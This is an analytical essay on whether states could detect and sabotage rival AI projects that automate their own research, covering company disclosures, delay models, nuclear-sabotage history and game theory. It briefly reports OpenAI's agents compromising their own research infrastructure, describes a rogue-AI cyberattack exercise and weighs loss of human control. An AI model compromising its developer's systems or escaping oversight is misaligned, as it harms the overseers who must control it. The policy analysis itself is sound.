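Talks could reduce this uncertainty. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to hold continuing discussions about how they would respond to specific developments. Diplomats could agree, for example, on whether an employee who only reads an AI's summary counts as supervising it, but they could not learn from talks whether a company's employees read more than the summary.

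### What Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in 2026

In September 2026, two leading companies published unusually detailed figures about their automated research. Anthropic announced that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August, up from less than 1% in February. The figure is based on a scale developed by the research group Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale as running from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human in the loop. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. "Leads" refers to AL4, where AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

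A recursion would presumably require AL5 for nearly all the work that goes into a new model, so by its own figures Anthropic had not begun one. How close it was is harder to judge. If the 26% is a share of working time, and AI cut that time to zero while everything else took as long as before, research would go only about 35% faster. But AI also helped with most of the remaining work, so the true speedup could be much larger. It could also be smaller if researchers spent much of their time waiting for chips.

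Outsiders' conclusions depend heavily on which measure a company chooses. The headline figure in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* was that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's code as of May. A foreign analyst who saw only that number might have thought Anthropic had nearly automated its research. Anthropic compiled the later index itself, from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work.

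OpenAI announced on September 6 that, by its own measurements, it had built an automated "research intern," which it defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, AI agents in its research organization were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labor. People still set the priorities, and over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully had needed at least one human intervention.

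An AI intern that works under human direction is on the permitted side of the line. OpenAI's next goal, an automated AI researcher that it hopes to have by March 2028, is harder to place. A rival government might fear such a system, but OpenAI describes it too as working under human supervision and could truthfully say that it was not fully autonomous. OpenAI would also decide for itself when it had reached the goal.

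An observer cannot easily compare the two companies, either, because Anthropic's index measures how independently AI works, while OpenAI mainly reports how much its staff use agents and how often the agents succeed. If companies adopted a common scale, governments could use it to define a red line, such as no AL5 work on the design of new models, but they would still have to trust whoever did the scoring.

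### What a company could hide

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* admits that the world cannot currently see what is happening inside AI labs. The company plans to embed outside evaluators and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. It has already given METR extensive access for a study of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research.

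Much can remain hidden from outsiders even after an independent assessment. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could publish their highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. METR was free to disclose that there were redactions. It added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about it.

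The redactions are understandable, but they remove much of what a rival government would want to know. The uncertainty may be a bigger problem for MAIM, because better spying would not necessarily resolve it. Hendrycks and colleagues claim that a single unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on projects at most AI companies. If so, a foreign agency could read the kind of messages Anthropic used to build its index and compile its own. It would then have to interpret evidence that puzzled Anthropic's researchers even though they could ask their colleagues what a message meant.

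The host government may not know much more. CSET finds that evidence about automated research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases by companies. A company could mislead its host without publishing a false number, for example by leaving its most automated team out of the measurement or describing someone who approves everything as a supervisor. Unlike a foreign government, the host can question employees and demand records, but it has to be willing to do so. In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary reports that in September 2026 President Trump dismissed fears about AI's risks as "a hoax" and rejected new rules.

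Sometimes the company itself may not know whether its project has crossed the line, so its honest statement that people were in charge could be wrong. OpenAI discovered in July that its own agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and temporarily shut down part of its training system.

So far, companies have published these figures without expecting anyone to attack them for it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, even called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules while the company was describing its progress (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). If a rival state announced that it would sabotage any company above a certain level of automation, companies near that level would have a strong reason to change their definitions or stop publishing. Companies trying to impress investors would still be tempted to exaggerate, so an analyst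 might not know whether the published numbers were too high or too low. A serious threat of sabotage could therefore leave the state that made it with less information than it has now.

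## Could sabotage stop a project, or only delay it?

If a foreign government correctly concludes that an American company has begun an intelligence recursion, the strength of the government's sabotage threat then depends on how much damage it could do. This is deterrence by denial. A company that expects to finish six months late has much less reason to hold back than one that expects never to finish. In his essay for MIRI, Abecassis doubts that sabotage can do more than delay a project. He grants that cautious leaders might give up if they thought failure likely enough, even when the expected gain favored continuing. But he thinks a threat of denial may be too weak unless it makes failure nearly certain.

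### Why a project looks fragile

People who are not defending MAIM agree with much of what Hendrycks and Khoja wrote in AI Frontiers about how vulnerable AI projects are. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how the United States might build superintelligence, concludes that security at the leading companies falls far short of what it would take to resist a determined attack by a hostile state. It describes major gaps in computer and physical security, and warns that Chinese components could carry hidden sabotage into American data centers.

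Large data centers are also expensive compared with the weapons that could damage them. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* points out that these buildings and their sensitive hardware are within range of cheap drones and ballistic missiles. This is true in the Gulf, but a cheap drone launched from China can't reach Texas. To attack the American mainland, a distant state would have to rely on hackers, agents or long-range missiles.

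*AI Sovereignty* (2026) mentions a slower method, in which a rival could use propaganda to amplify local opposition to data centers and to the power and water projects that supply them. That might delay data centers planned for next year, but it would do little to a training run already under way.

### Copies, spare computers and repairs

An AI project can be easy to damage but hard to stop, because its most valuable product is a file. Engineers save copies of a model at intervals during training so that a power cut doesn't erase months of work. A model made up of a trillion numbers, at two bytes each, takes up about two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Resuming training exactly where it stopped requires several times as much data. Destroying a data center would destroy its chips, but probably not every copy of the model.

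Saved copies also limit what covert sabotage can do. Abecassis points out that developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference long before training ended and could return to the last good copy. They would lose roughly the time between the sabotage and its discovery. If they took three months to notice, the sabotage could delay the project more than losing many of its chips would.

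Delaney suggests that sabotage could succeed without causing any delay. China might insert malicious code into American training runs, or merely say that it had, and the United States might then not trust its own models with military tasks. The company would still have its superintelligence, but its government would get less of an advantage from it. A claim of sabotage would be easy to make and hard to disprove, though officials who expected a bluff might ignore it.

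To stop a project, malware that destroys equipment would have to reach most of the project's hardware before anyone intervened. Abecassis thinks this is unlikely, because the chips may be of different types and belong to different operators, and engineers could turn off the power. His point about variety applies better to a whole country than to one project, since a large training run often uses thousands of identical chips in one place.

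Wildeford and Delaney add that a company could rebuild a destroyed data center or move its training elsewhere. The chips in a training run constantly exchange results, so engineers prefer to keep them close together. But Google said in 2023 that it had trained its first Gemini models across several data centers, and newer methods let distant groups of chips exchange results less often. If these methods keep improving, an attacker will have to hit more sites.

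Delaney answers that computing is still very centralized, and that protecting or dispersing it would take so much time and money that China might catch up. How well a company could recover therefore depends on what it has already built. Amazon's Gulf services were still badly disrupted more than six months after the first strikes, although most customers had moved elsewhere. Moving would be harder for a frontier project than for a bank, because few other sites have enough suitable chips.

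Governments also have reasons unrelated to superintelligence to protect data centers. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) argues for "continuity of compute," which means keeping AI data centers running through attacks and accidents, because banks, hospitals and emergency services increasingly depend on them. Backup power and spare capacity built for this purpose would also help a frontier project survive sabotage, which might alarm rivals.

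### How late would the project be?

Suppose a project needs 12 more months, and sabotage removes 40% of its computing for 6 months. If progress is proportional to computing, the project does 60% of its normal work during those 6 months, or 3.6 months' worth, and finishes 2.4 months late.

The table shows what happens if the attacks recur or the company also loses part of the model and has to redo the work.

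| What happens | Project finishes after | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| One attack | 14.4 months | 2.4 months |
| Two attacks, one after the other | 16.8 months | 4.8 months |
| Attacks keep 40% of computing out of action throughout | 20 months | 8 months |
| One attack, and the newest surviving copy is a month old | 15.4 months | 3.4 months |
| One attack, and six months of training are lost | 20.4 months | 8.4 months |

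Repeated attacks delay a project much more than a single one, but even constant attacks on this scale don't stop it. To double the project's length, the attacker would have to keep half its computing out of action until the end. Barnett and Scher question whether anyone could keep up such a campaign. Each attack teaches the victim to defend against the method used, so the attacker might run out of methods that work.

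Losing the model would be worse than losing the chips for a few months, but an attacker would have to find and destroy every saved copy, including any that the company keeps offline.

The real delay could be shorter than in the example because a company can move chips from other work. If it uses as many chips to serve customers as it does for the project, it could replace the whole loss by moving 40% of those chips to the project, losing revenue but avoiding a delay. The delay could also be longer, because a company that suspected hidden sabotage might stop training for weeks to look for it, even if every chip still worked.

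Whether a 2.4-month delay matters depends on how far behind the rival is. A rival two months behind would finish first, by about 12 days. One six months behind would still finish 3.6 months after the company. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimated later that year that the United States had ten times as much computing power as China, which it considered equivalent to a lead of one to two years. On either estimate, China would still be behind after a 2.4-month delay. Delaying one company might also only put another American company in the lead, so China would have to delay all the leading companies at once.

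Theft could close the gap faster. In a comment under Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of MAIM says that stealing a model's weights is arguably a maiming attack too, because it reduces one state's advantage over another. A thief with too few chips would still struggle to keep up. Theft also wouldn't address the other fear, that the company will lose control of its system, since more people would then have the system.

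A short delay could still be decisive at the start of a recursion, when a company's lead of a few months can grow into a lead of years. An attack that delayed the company's start by more than its lead would let a rival start first. So sabotage might prevent one company or country from gaining a monopoly without preventing superintelligence. A government that feared only American dominance might accept that outcome, but one that feared any uncontrolled superintelligence would have to stop its own companies too.

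Delaney counts sabotage as successful if it delays American AI by at least six months. In Delaney's example, an attacker could do this by removing all of the project's computing power for six months or half of it for a year. Such a delay could give governments time to negotiate, but it would not make the project fail.

### A model of attacks on national computing

A quantitative model of missile strikes and other physical attacks on American and Chinese computing suggests that even very large attacks would only delay superintelligence. The model assumes that a country reaches superintelligence at a set level of effective computing, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, since an algorithm that needs half as many calculations is as good as twice the hardware. It projects how much computing each country would have, estimates how fast additional computing would improve algorithms,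 and calculates how much later a country would reach that level if it lost part of its computing.

Destroying 50% to 90% of a country's existing AI computing would make surprisingly little difference if the country kept adding computing quickly. As a simplified example, suppose a country has 100 units of computing and doubles the total every year. An attack destroys 90 units, but the country still installs new chips on its original schedule. After one year it has 110 units instead of 200. After three years it has 710 instead of 800, and it reaches 800 less than two months late.

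The longest delay from attacks on chip production was nearly ten times the longest from attacks on existing data centers, because most of the chips a project would use had not been made yet. But attacks on chip production worked best early, before there was much evidence of danger. By the time a system was obviously close to superintelligence, the country had already installed most of the chips it needed.

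Attacking data centers and chip factories together made the delay shrink more slowly. The longest delays came from a campaign that destroyed 90% of existing computing capacity and then 90% of what the country added each month. Even so, no modeled attack in the final year before superintelligence delayed it by more than three years. The modeler's rough overall range is one to five years.

The victim could also recover much of the lost time by concentrating its remaining chips. In one version, the government gave 90% of the surviving computing to the leading company, which used all of it for research. This nearly canceled the effect of a combined attack on data centers and chip factories. After a weaker attack, the leading company could even end up with more computing than if there had been no attack. A blockade of Taiwan intended to slow the leading American project might therefore speed it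 up.

The modeler doubts that China could carry out an attack on this scale. China would have to hit dozens of well-defended sites far from home, and damage to the chip supply would also hurt Chinese companies, which rely on imported chips. The United States would have fewer sites to hit in China but would still face a nuclear-armed opponent.

These results depend on strong assumptions. In the model, the victim keeps racing and paying to rebuild, although real investors might refuse to finance another data center after the first one burned. The model covers only physical attacks on computing hardware, not hacking, theft or the loss of key staff. It also depends on a forecast of how quickly AI research speeds itself up. If algorithms improved more slowly, chips would matter more and the delays would be longer.

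Delaney mentions a far more destructive possibility, nuclear explosions high above the United States, which could damage electronics and the power grid over much of the country and might set AI back by years. A state prepared to do this would no longer be trying to keep the conflict limited.

Abecassis reports similar results from tabletop exercises, in which people play governments and companies in an imagined crisis. In the exercises he describes, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret, and both projects slowed but continued. He had not yet seen spying, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halt AI development. He acknowledges that the sample is small. The exercises are also better evidence of how players behave than of how well sabotage works, because whoever runs the game usually decides how much damage an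 attack does.

### What sabotage did to nuclear programs

States have sabotaged nuclear programs several times, and scholars still dispute the results. On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. Iraq never rebuilt it. Supporters of the attack say it deprived Iraq of a possible source of plutonium, and that Iraq still had no bomb when the Gulf War began in 1991. Skeptics reply that Iraq could hardly have made much plutonium at Osirak with foreign technicians and inspectors on site.

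The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who used Iraqi sources, concluded in 2011 that the attack had mixed effects. It forced Iraq onto a slower technical path, but it also prompted Iraq to start a secret weapons program, which brought the country to the threshold of a bomb a decade later. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who defected, said the program had grown from 400 people and $400 million to 7,000 people and $10 billion. His numbers may be unreliable, since some of his later claims about Iraqi weapons proved wrong.

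The Stuxnet malware seems to have done less harm to Iran's nuclear program. Analysts estimate that Iran replaced about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at its Natanz plant in late 2009 and early 2010. American officials reportedly believed that the wider sabotage effort had delayed Iran by 18 months to two years. But the researcher Ivanka Barzashka argued in 2013 that Iran's capacity to enrich uranium grew during the attack, and that the malware may have helped Iran by exposing weaknesses that Iran could then fix.

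In June 2025, Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, including Fordow, an enrichment plant under a mountain. President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the main facilities. A leaked preliminary American intelligence assessment estimated a delay of only a few months, while the Pentagon later said one to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, thought Iran could be enriching uranium again within months. Inspectors could not account for about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. Nobody can know how long Iran would have taken to recover, because the United States and Israel attacked it again in February 2026.

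This history is better evidence that sabotage can delay a project, perhaps for a long time, than that it can stop a determined government. Iraq and Iran both kept their scientists' knowledge, and an AI company would keep most of its researchers' knowledge too. Both countries also responded by protecting or hiding their work.

AI would be harder to sabotage in one important way, because a company can copy a model and send it to another continent in hours, whereas Iran could not copy its enriched uranium. Iraq and Iran were also much weaker than the states that attacked them, while the United States and China can defend their own territory and hit back. On the other hand, a large data center is far harder to fit inside a mountain than an enrichment plant.

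A delay could also change which AI company leads, since the companies may be only months apart. The same delay would hardly matter to a nuclear program. If Israel delayed Iran by a year, it did not do so to let another country get the bomb first. A year's delay to an AI project is worth little unless governments use it to agree on limits rather than to build better-protected data centers.

### When AI defends the project

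AI may make a leading project harder to sabotage just as the project becomes more dangerous. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute and leading developers reported that the best models were quickly getting better at hacking. A model that can find flaws in a rival's network can also find them in its owner's, and the company with the best model can use it before anyone else. The company can have the model search its software for weaknesses, watch for intruders and repair damage faster than people can.

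A company that fixes most of the flaws in its network may still be open to sabotage. Suppose the network has 100 serious flaws and the company's model finds and fixes 99 of them. A rival with an older model that has a 50% chance of finding any given flaw still has an even chance of finding the one that remains. If the company had fixed only 90, the rival would almost certainly find at least one of the other ten. The defenders may notice an intruder and remove it before it can ruin the project, but the company would still need a large advantage to feel safe.

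Better software also can't fix every weakness. An employee with legitimate access may help a foreign government, and a company in a hurry may ignore a warning from its own security tools. AI systems can cause damage themselves, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

If a company did secure its network, missiles would become its rivals' main threat. They would still work for a while, because AI that protects a network doesn't protect the building from missiles. A much more advanced system might eventually help against missiles too. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* suggests that superintelligence could override cyber defenses and disable an enemy's command systems before an attack is launched. Forecasts of such abilities keep changing, and the essay treats this as one possibility among several.

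Weapons and the systems that control them are also slow to replace. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) cites America's Columbia-class submarines. Construction of the first began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the navy plans to keep the class in service until late in the century. If AI sped up research enough, an opponent might find ways to defeat such systems faster than their owner could modify them. The example concerns America's own deterrent, but a state that relied on missiles to threaten an AI project would have the same problem.

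An attack is most likely to work early in the project. While a rival spent months detecting recursive self-improvement and deciding what to do, the company could use its faster research to strengthen its defenses. A rival that expected this would want to attack early, when it had the least evidence that the project was dangerous.

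## Would a state carry out the threat?

If a project gets harder to sabotage as it advances, a worried foreign government has a reason to attack early. But governments have often watched a rival grow stronger and left it alone, because war is expensive and the danger may never arrive. A company and its host state will take a threat of sabotage seriously only if they think the foreign government would be better off carrying it out than backing down.

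### Why states fight preventive wars

War puzzles political scientists because the two sides could instead agree to its likely outcome in advance and share what the fighting would destroy. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon gave two main reasons why they sometimes fail to reach such an agreement. The first is that each side has private information about its strength and resolve, and an incentive to exaggerate both. The second is that one side cannot commit itself to honoring the agreement later.

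Preventive wars come mostly from the second problem. Suppose two countries are dividing something worth 100. If the stronger country fought today, it would end up with 50 after subtracting its losses from the war. In five years its rival will have overtaken it, and the same war would leave it with only 10. The rival offers to let it keep 55 forever, which would be better for both than fighting now. But nothing will force the rival to keep that promise in five years, so the stronger country attacks today. This can happen even if neither side is aggressive or misinformed, as long as the coming shift in power is large compared with the losses from war.

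Superintelligence could cause a very large shift in power. Delaney discusses how the United States might make a promise of restraint believable. The specification for its AI models, which sets out how they should behave, could forbid them to help overthrow foreign governments and require them to block any attempt to build a successor without this rule. He suspects that the United States would not want to accept such a strict limit. If a private company owned the model, the promise would have to bind the company as well as the government, and China would need some way to check that nobody had retrained the model.

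Fearon treats the shift in power as given, but states usually choose whether to build the weapons that cause it. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro account for this choice in *Known Unknowns* (2014). If a state knows that its rival would notice a weapons program and attack to stop it, the state has no reason to start one, and there is no war. War becomes likely when the rival can't be sure whether a program exists. The state may then start one in the hope of going unnoticed, and the rival may attack a state that has no program, as the United States did in Iraq in 2003.

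This is close to a formal version of MAIM and was published 11 years before it. It supports Hendrycks and colleagues' claim that a threat of sabotage can keep the peace, but only where outsiders can see what a project is doing. They may not be able to see this when research is automated.

### The attacker's calculation

A government that cared only about expected consequences would attack if

p × r × H > C

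Here p is the probability that the alarm is true and the project has crossed the line, and r is how much the attack would reduce the chance of disaster if it has. H is the harm the disaster would do to the attacking state, and C is that state's expected loss from attacking, including from retaliation.

The figures in the table are invented, except that the 30% comes from the earlier example of intelligence agencies watching 1,000 projects. The missile strike itself counts as a loss of 20 units. It also carries a 5% chance of a major war, which would be a loss of 2,000, so the risk of war adds an expected loss of 100.

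| | Cyberattack | Missile strike |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the alarm is true (p) | 30% | 30% |
| Reduction in the chance of disaster (r) | 10 points | 20 points |
| Harm of the disaster (H) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Expected benefit | 30 | 60 |
| Expected cost (C) | 10 | 120 |
| Worth doing? | Yes | No |

The government hacks the data center rather than launching missiles. Better intelligence would not change that choice. If a second, independent alarm raised p to 77%, the benefit of a missile strike (154) would exceed its cost (120), but a cyberattack would still be the better option, with a benefit of 77 and a cost of 10. On these figures, a missile strike makes sense only if the company's defenses keep the hackers out and the evidence is strong.

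A cyberattack can also be worth trying even when it will probably fail. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, points this out in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Good defenses discourage an attacker only if attacking has some downside, and some ways of attacking AI projects have very little. In the table, the cyberattack would be worthwhile even if it reduced the chance of disaster by only four percentage points.

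The test leaves out the option of waiting. The government might learn in another month whether the alarm was true, although by then the project might be better defended. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that a state that built AGI would not automatically dominate the others, because it would still have to turn the technology into wealth, weapons and influence, and it might fail. A rival might therefore have time to respond after the breakthrough, which is a reason to wait. Hendrycks and colleagues assume that a rival would not have that time.

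### How much harm would a rival's AI do?

In his chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that AGI would not free any state from the danger of nuclear retaliation. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at nearly the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse, and the defender could add decoys or choose its movements at random. Even a perfect missile shield would not be enough, since a desperate state could smuggle small nuclear weapons into its enemy's cities.

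Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the bigger side usually wins. A confrontation between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weak state that cares more about the outcome can outbid a strong one. North Korea has a tiny economy, but its arsenal protects it from invasion by far richer countries. AGI that made the United States much richer would not make China any safer to invade. He concludes that the fear of a rival getting AGI first does not justify a preemptive attack.

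If he is right, H is much smaller than Hendrycks and colleagues assume. If H is reduced from 1,000 to 300 in the table, the benefit of the cyberattack falls to 9, just below its cost. A state's own nuclear arsenal therefore discourages it from sabotage by reducing the harm it has to fear from a rival's AI, and the target's arsenal discourages it further by raising the cost of attacking.

Fearon accepts that his argument would fail if an AI could control people's minds, though he thinks this is fanciful. He says little about the other reason to fear a runaway project, which is that nobody will control it. A nuclear arsenal may not deter an uncontrolled AI the way it deters a government that wants to survive.

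Mueller objects that leaders act on what they believe. A president who thinks a rival is about to neutralize his missiles may attack even if Fearon is right that it can't be done. Chinese leaders might also have beliefs that make sabotage less appealing. They might be content to let Americans make the breakthrough and then copy it, which would make spying more useful than sabotage. Or they might doubt that Washington could control and use an AGI that belonged to a private company. American domination would then seem less likely, though they might worry about the company itself.

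Uncertainty might make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, but it might also discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger whose size and timing are unclear, according to a RAND analysis reposted as *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*.

### China in 1964 and Iraq in 1981

President Kennedy was deeply worried about a Chinese atomic bomb. In July 1963 he had his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would help stop China's nuclear program or accept American action against it. Khrushchev showed no interest. American officials studied air strikes, covert sabotage and commando raids from Taiwan.

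In 1964, Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued against attacking China's nuclear facilities. He expected a small Chinese arsenal to change the balance of power very little. He also argued that the United States might not know where all the important facilities were, and that China could rebuild the ones it lost. On September 15, President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack it unprovoked, and the president accepted their view. They left open striking the facilities if war broke out for another reason. China tested its first bomb on October 16, although American intelligence analysts had judged in August that a test was unlikely before the end of the year.

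Israel, by contrast, bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. Prime Minister Menachem Begin believed that an Iraqi bomb would threaten Israel's existence. Some of his senior advisers, including the head of the Mossad intelligence agency, opposed the raid. But the target was a single building in a known location, and Iraq was busy fighting Iran. The reactor was also close to starting up, and bombing it after that could have spread radioactive material. Israel had apparently tried covert methods first. In 1979, saboteurs widely believed to be Israeli blew up parts for the reactor in a French warehouse.

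The inequality fits both decisions fairly well. Begin expected enormous harm from an Iraqi bomb, thought one raid would do a lot to prevent it, and had little reason to fear retaliation. Johnson's advisers expected moderate harm, doubted that an attack would achieve much, and worried about a wider war in Asia.

Chinese leaders deciding whether to sabotage an American AI project might fear the kind of harm that Begin feared when he ordered the bombing of Iraq's reactor in 1981. In nearly every other way, their decision would resemble Johnson's in 1964, when he chose not to attack China's nuclear program. They would face many sites, uncertain intelligence and a powerful enemy. The United States could also answer an attack with nuclear weapons, which neither Iraq in 1981 nor China in 1964 could have done. In 1969, when China had a small nuclear arsenal, Soviet officials hinted at an attack on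 its nuclear sites and asked how other governments would react, but they did not carry it out.

### Burdette and Demelash on preventive attack

The most systematic study of preventive war over AI is *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash. It assumes rapid progress toward AGI, sets out the variables that make preventive war more or less likely, and applies them to three scenarios. It concludes that war is unlikely in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to go to war to preserve its monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one.

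MAIM assumes that a state falling behind would attack the leader. Such a state has more to fear, but it also faces the stronger opponent, which makes its threat less credible. A state that already has AGI, by contrast, may expect to win easily and lose little by attacking. If Burdette and Demelash are right, the company in most danger may be the one in second place, which the leader's government might attack however carefully the company did its research.

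The revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps the main conclusion that war is unlikely, but it now compares the likelihood of preventive "attacks" instead of preventive wars. The change matters because a state could sabotage a training run without starting a war. War can be unlikely even if states do a good deal of hacking, and Hendrycks and colleagues also expect most maiming attacks to stay on the lower rungs of the escalation ladder.

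According to Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, the paper concludes that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. The newsletter described a dilemma for anyone who advises governments. Officials who understand how much AI could change the world may be more tempted to attack, but keeping them ignorant isn't responsible either. MAIM depends on leaders believing in superintelligence, so its supporters face the same dilemma.

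### Why would the target yield?

Rehman and colleagues objected that a state that halts its AI program to avoid sabotage loses the program anyway. A calculation shows when this objection holds. Suppose a project is worth 100 units to its owner if it works, sabotage has a 60% chance of defeating it, and a defeated project also leaves 20 units of damage. The expected value of defiance is then 40% of 100 minus 60% of 20, or 28 units. If yielding is worth nothing, the owner should carry on unless the chance of successful sabotage is above 83%.

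But suppose the threat covers only fully automated research, and the owner can still earn 35 units from slower and safer work. Yielding is then better for the owner than defiance, and the threat works as long as sabotage would succeed more than 54% of the time. Hendrycks and Khoja have this situation in mind when they say in AI Frontiers that tying threats to the riskiest methods would steer a project toward less risky ones.

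Their other answer was that protection would use up resources and so slow a rival that raced regardless. If protection used up 10 of the 100 units, defiance would be worth 24 instead of 28. This effect is modest and depends on whether the owner spends those resources on protection. Hendrycks and Khoja think other states could justify stronger measures against a rival that protected its project and refused to negotiate, but the rival might see its behavior as ordinary self-defense.

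An American company that paused while Chinese companies carried on would lose its lead, but it would lose much less if everyone paused. Delaney expects that China would provoke the United States if it sabotaged American AI while racing ahead with its own. He thinks that if China were worried enough to attack, it would probably also accept limits on its own AI in return for an American slowdown.

Pride could keep a government from yielding to the threat. Rehman and colleagues called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive," and an American president might say the same and refuse to submit. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act and the threat is a form of self-defense. They expect governments to accept this view as they learn what superintelligence could do. Until then, a government that wanted to yield would need an excuse. Delaney suggests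 it could say it was slowing down because of its own safety concerns.

### Two game-theory models

Two RAND papers model the choice between racing and restraint mathematically. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) describes two identical countries that each choose a cautious or an accelerated pace. At least one is certain to build AGI. The first to do so receives A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first, but if only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to x. If at least one accelerates, both lose c because of the extra danger.

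When the other country is cautious, a country gains by accelerating if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. For example, if A is 100, B is 20, x is 30% and c is 10, the product is 0.2 × 80 = 16, which is 6 more than c, so the country gains 6 units by accelerating. The table shows what a country can expect from each combination.

| | Other country is cautious | Other country accelerates |
|---|---|---|
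| It is cautious | 60 | 34 |
| It accelerates | 66 | 50 |

The two countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, but both get 50 if they both accelerate and 60 if they are both cautious. If c were 25 instead of 10, accelerating against a cautious rival would bring only 51, so mutual caution would be stable. But a country that expected its rival to accelerate would still accelerate too, because it would bear the shared danger either way.

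Abraham and colleagues do not include sabotage in their model, but it is easy to add. If a country that accelerates can expect to lose 7 units to sabotage, accelerating against a cautious rival brings 59, and mutual caution becomes stable. So a threat may work without being devastating, as long as it makes up the difference between the temptation to accelerate and the existing danger of doing so. The expected loss would have to exceed 16 to rule out a race in which each country accelerates because it expects the other to.

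In a longer version of the game, the countries choose a pace once and keep to it through many rounds, and AGI may arrive in any round. Until it does, they earn ordinary profits from AI. In the example, if the chance of AGI is 10% per round, mutual caution is stable when a cautious country earns at least 0.67 units more per round than it would by accelerating alone. At 50% per round, the difference must be at least 6 units. Restraint gets harder to sustain as AGI gets closer. Cooperation becomes easier if each country can punish the other for accelerating, but this works only if each can see what the other is doing.

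The model also assumes that both countries see the same risks and that governments decide how fast their companies go. A government that can't restrain its companies doesn't really have that choice.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) does include sabotage. In its basic game, the United States and China would grow most by cooperating, but each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. Root then adds decisive new weapons, repeated play and the possibility of preemptive strikes, and each addition makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when he includes dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse or loss of control.

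Mutual sabotage in Root's basic game also differs from deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues want sabotage to be a penalty that a state can avoid by holding back. If the other side's best choice is to sabotage regardless, a company gains nothing by being cautious.

### Simulated crises

RAND has also run a series of exercises called "Day After AGI," in which participants advise the president during an imagined crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of one scenario. Participants first heard that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. They then learned that a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI already and wanted government support. Someone playing the national security adviser led the discussion.

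Participants in the exercises spent much of their time on whether the claims were true and how long any advantage would last. Those who thought AGI would give the first country a lasting advantage favored more aggressive responses, taken quickly enough to bypass the government's normal procedures. Those who worried most about falling behind China wanted to hold back Chinese AI or speed up American AI. Those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China. Predd and colleagues do not report a single preferred response, so the exercises show how much the response depends on what a president's advisers believe.

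The participants also focused mainly on helping the American company. They discussed investing in AI, relaxing energy regulations and giving companies access to classified data. A host government that reacts to foreign competition this way is unlikely to restrain its companies at a rival's request.

RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on a "Robot Insurgency" describes another scenario, in which rogue AI agents carried out a global cyberattack. Participants playing the president's senior security officials found that they first needed to know who was responsible. A government whose training run had failed mysteriously would also need to know this before it could respond.

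### Who could make the threat?

China has the strongest combination of motive and means. It is the closest competitor to the United States, and in 2024 American agencies said that Chinese state hackers had gained access to American energy, water and communications networks so they could disrupt them in a crisis. China denied this. Delaney mentions a weakness in China's record, its history of "final warnings" that came to little. He also thinks attacks on American data centers would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan.

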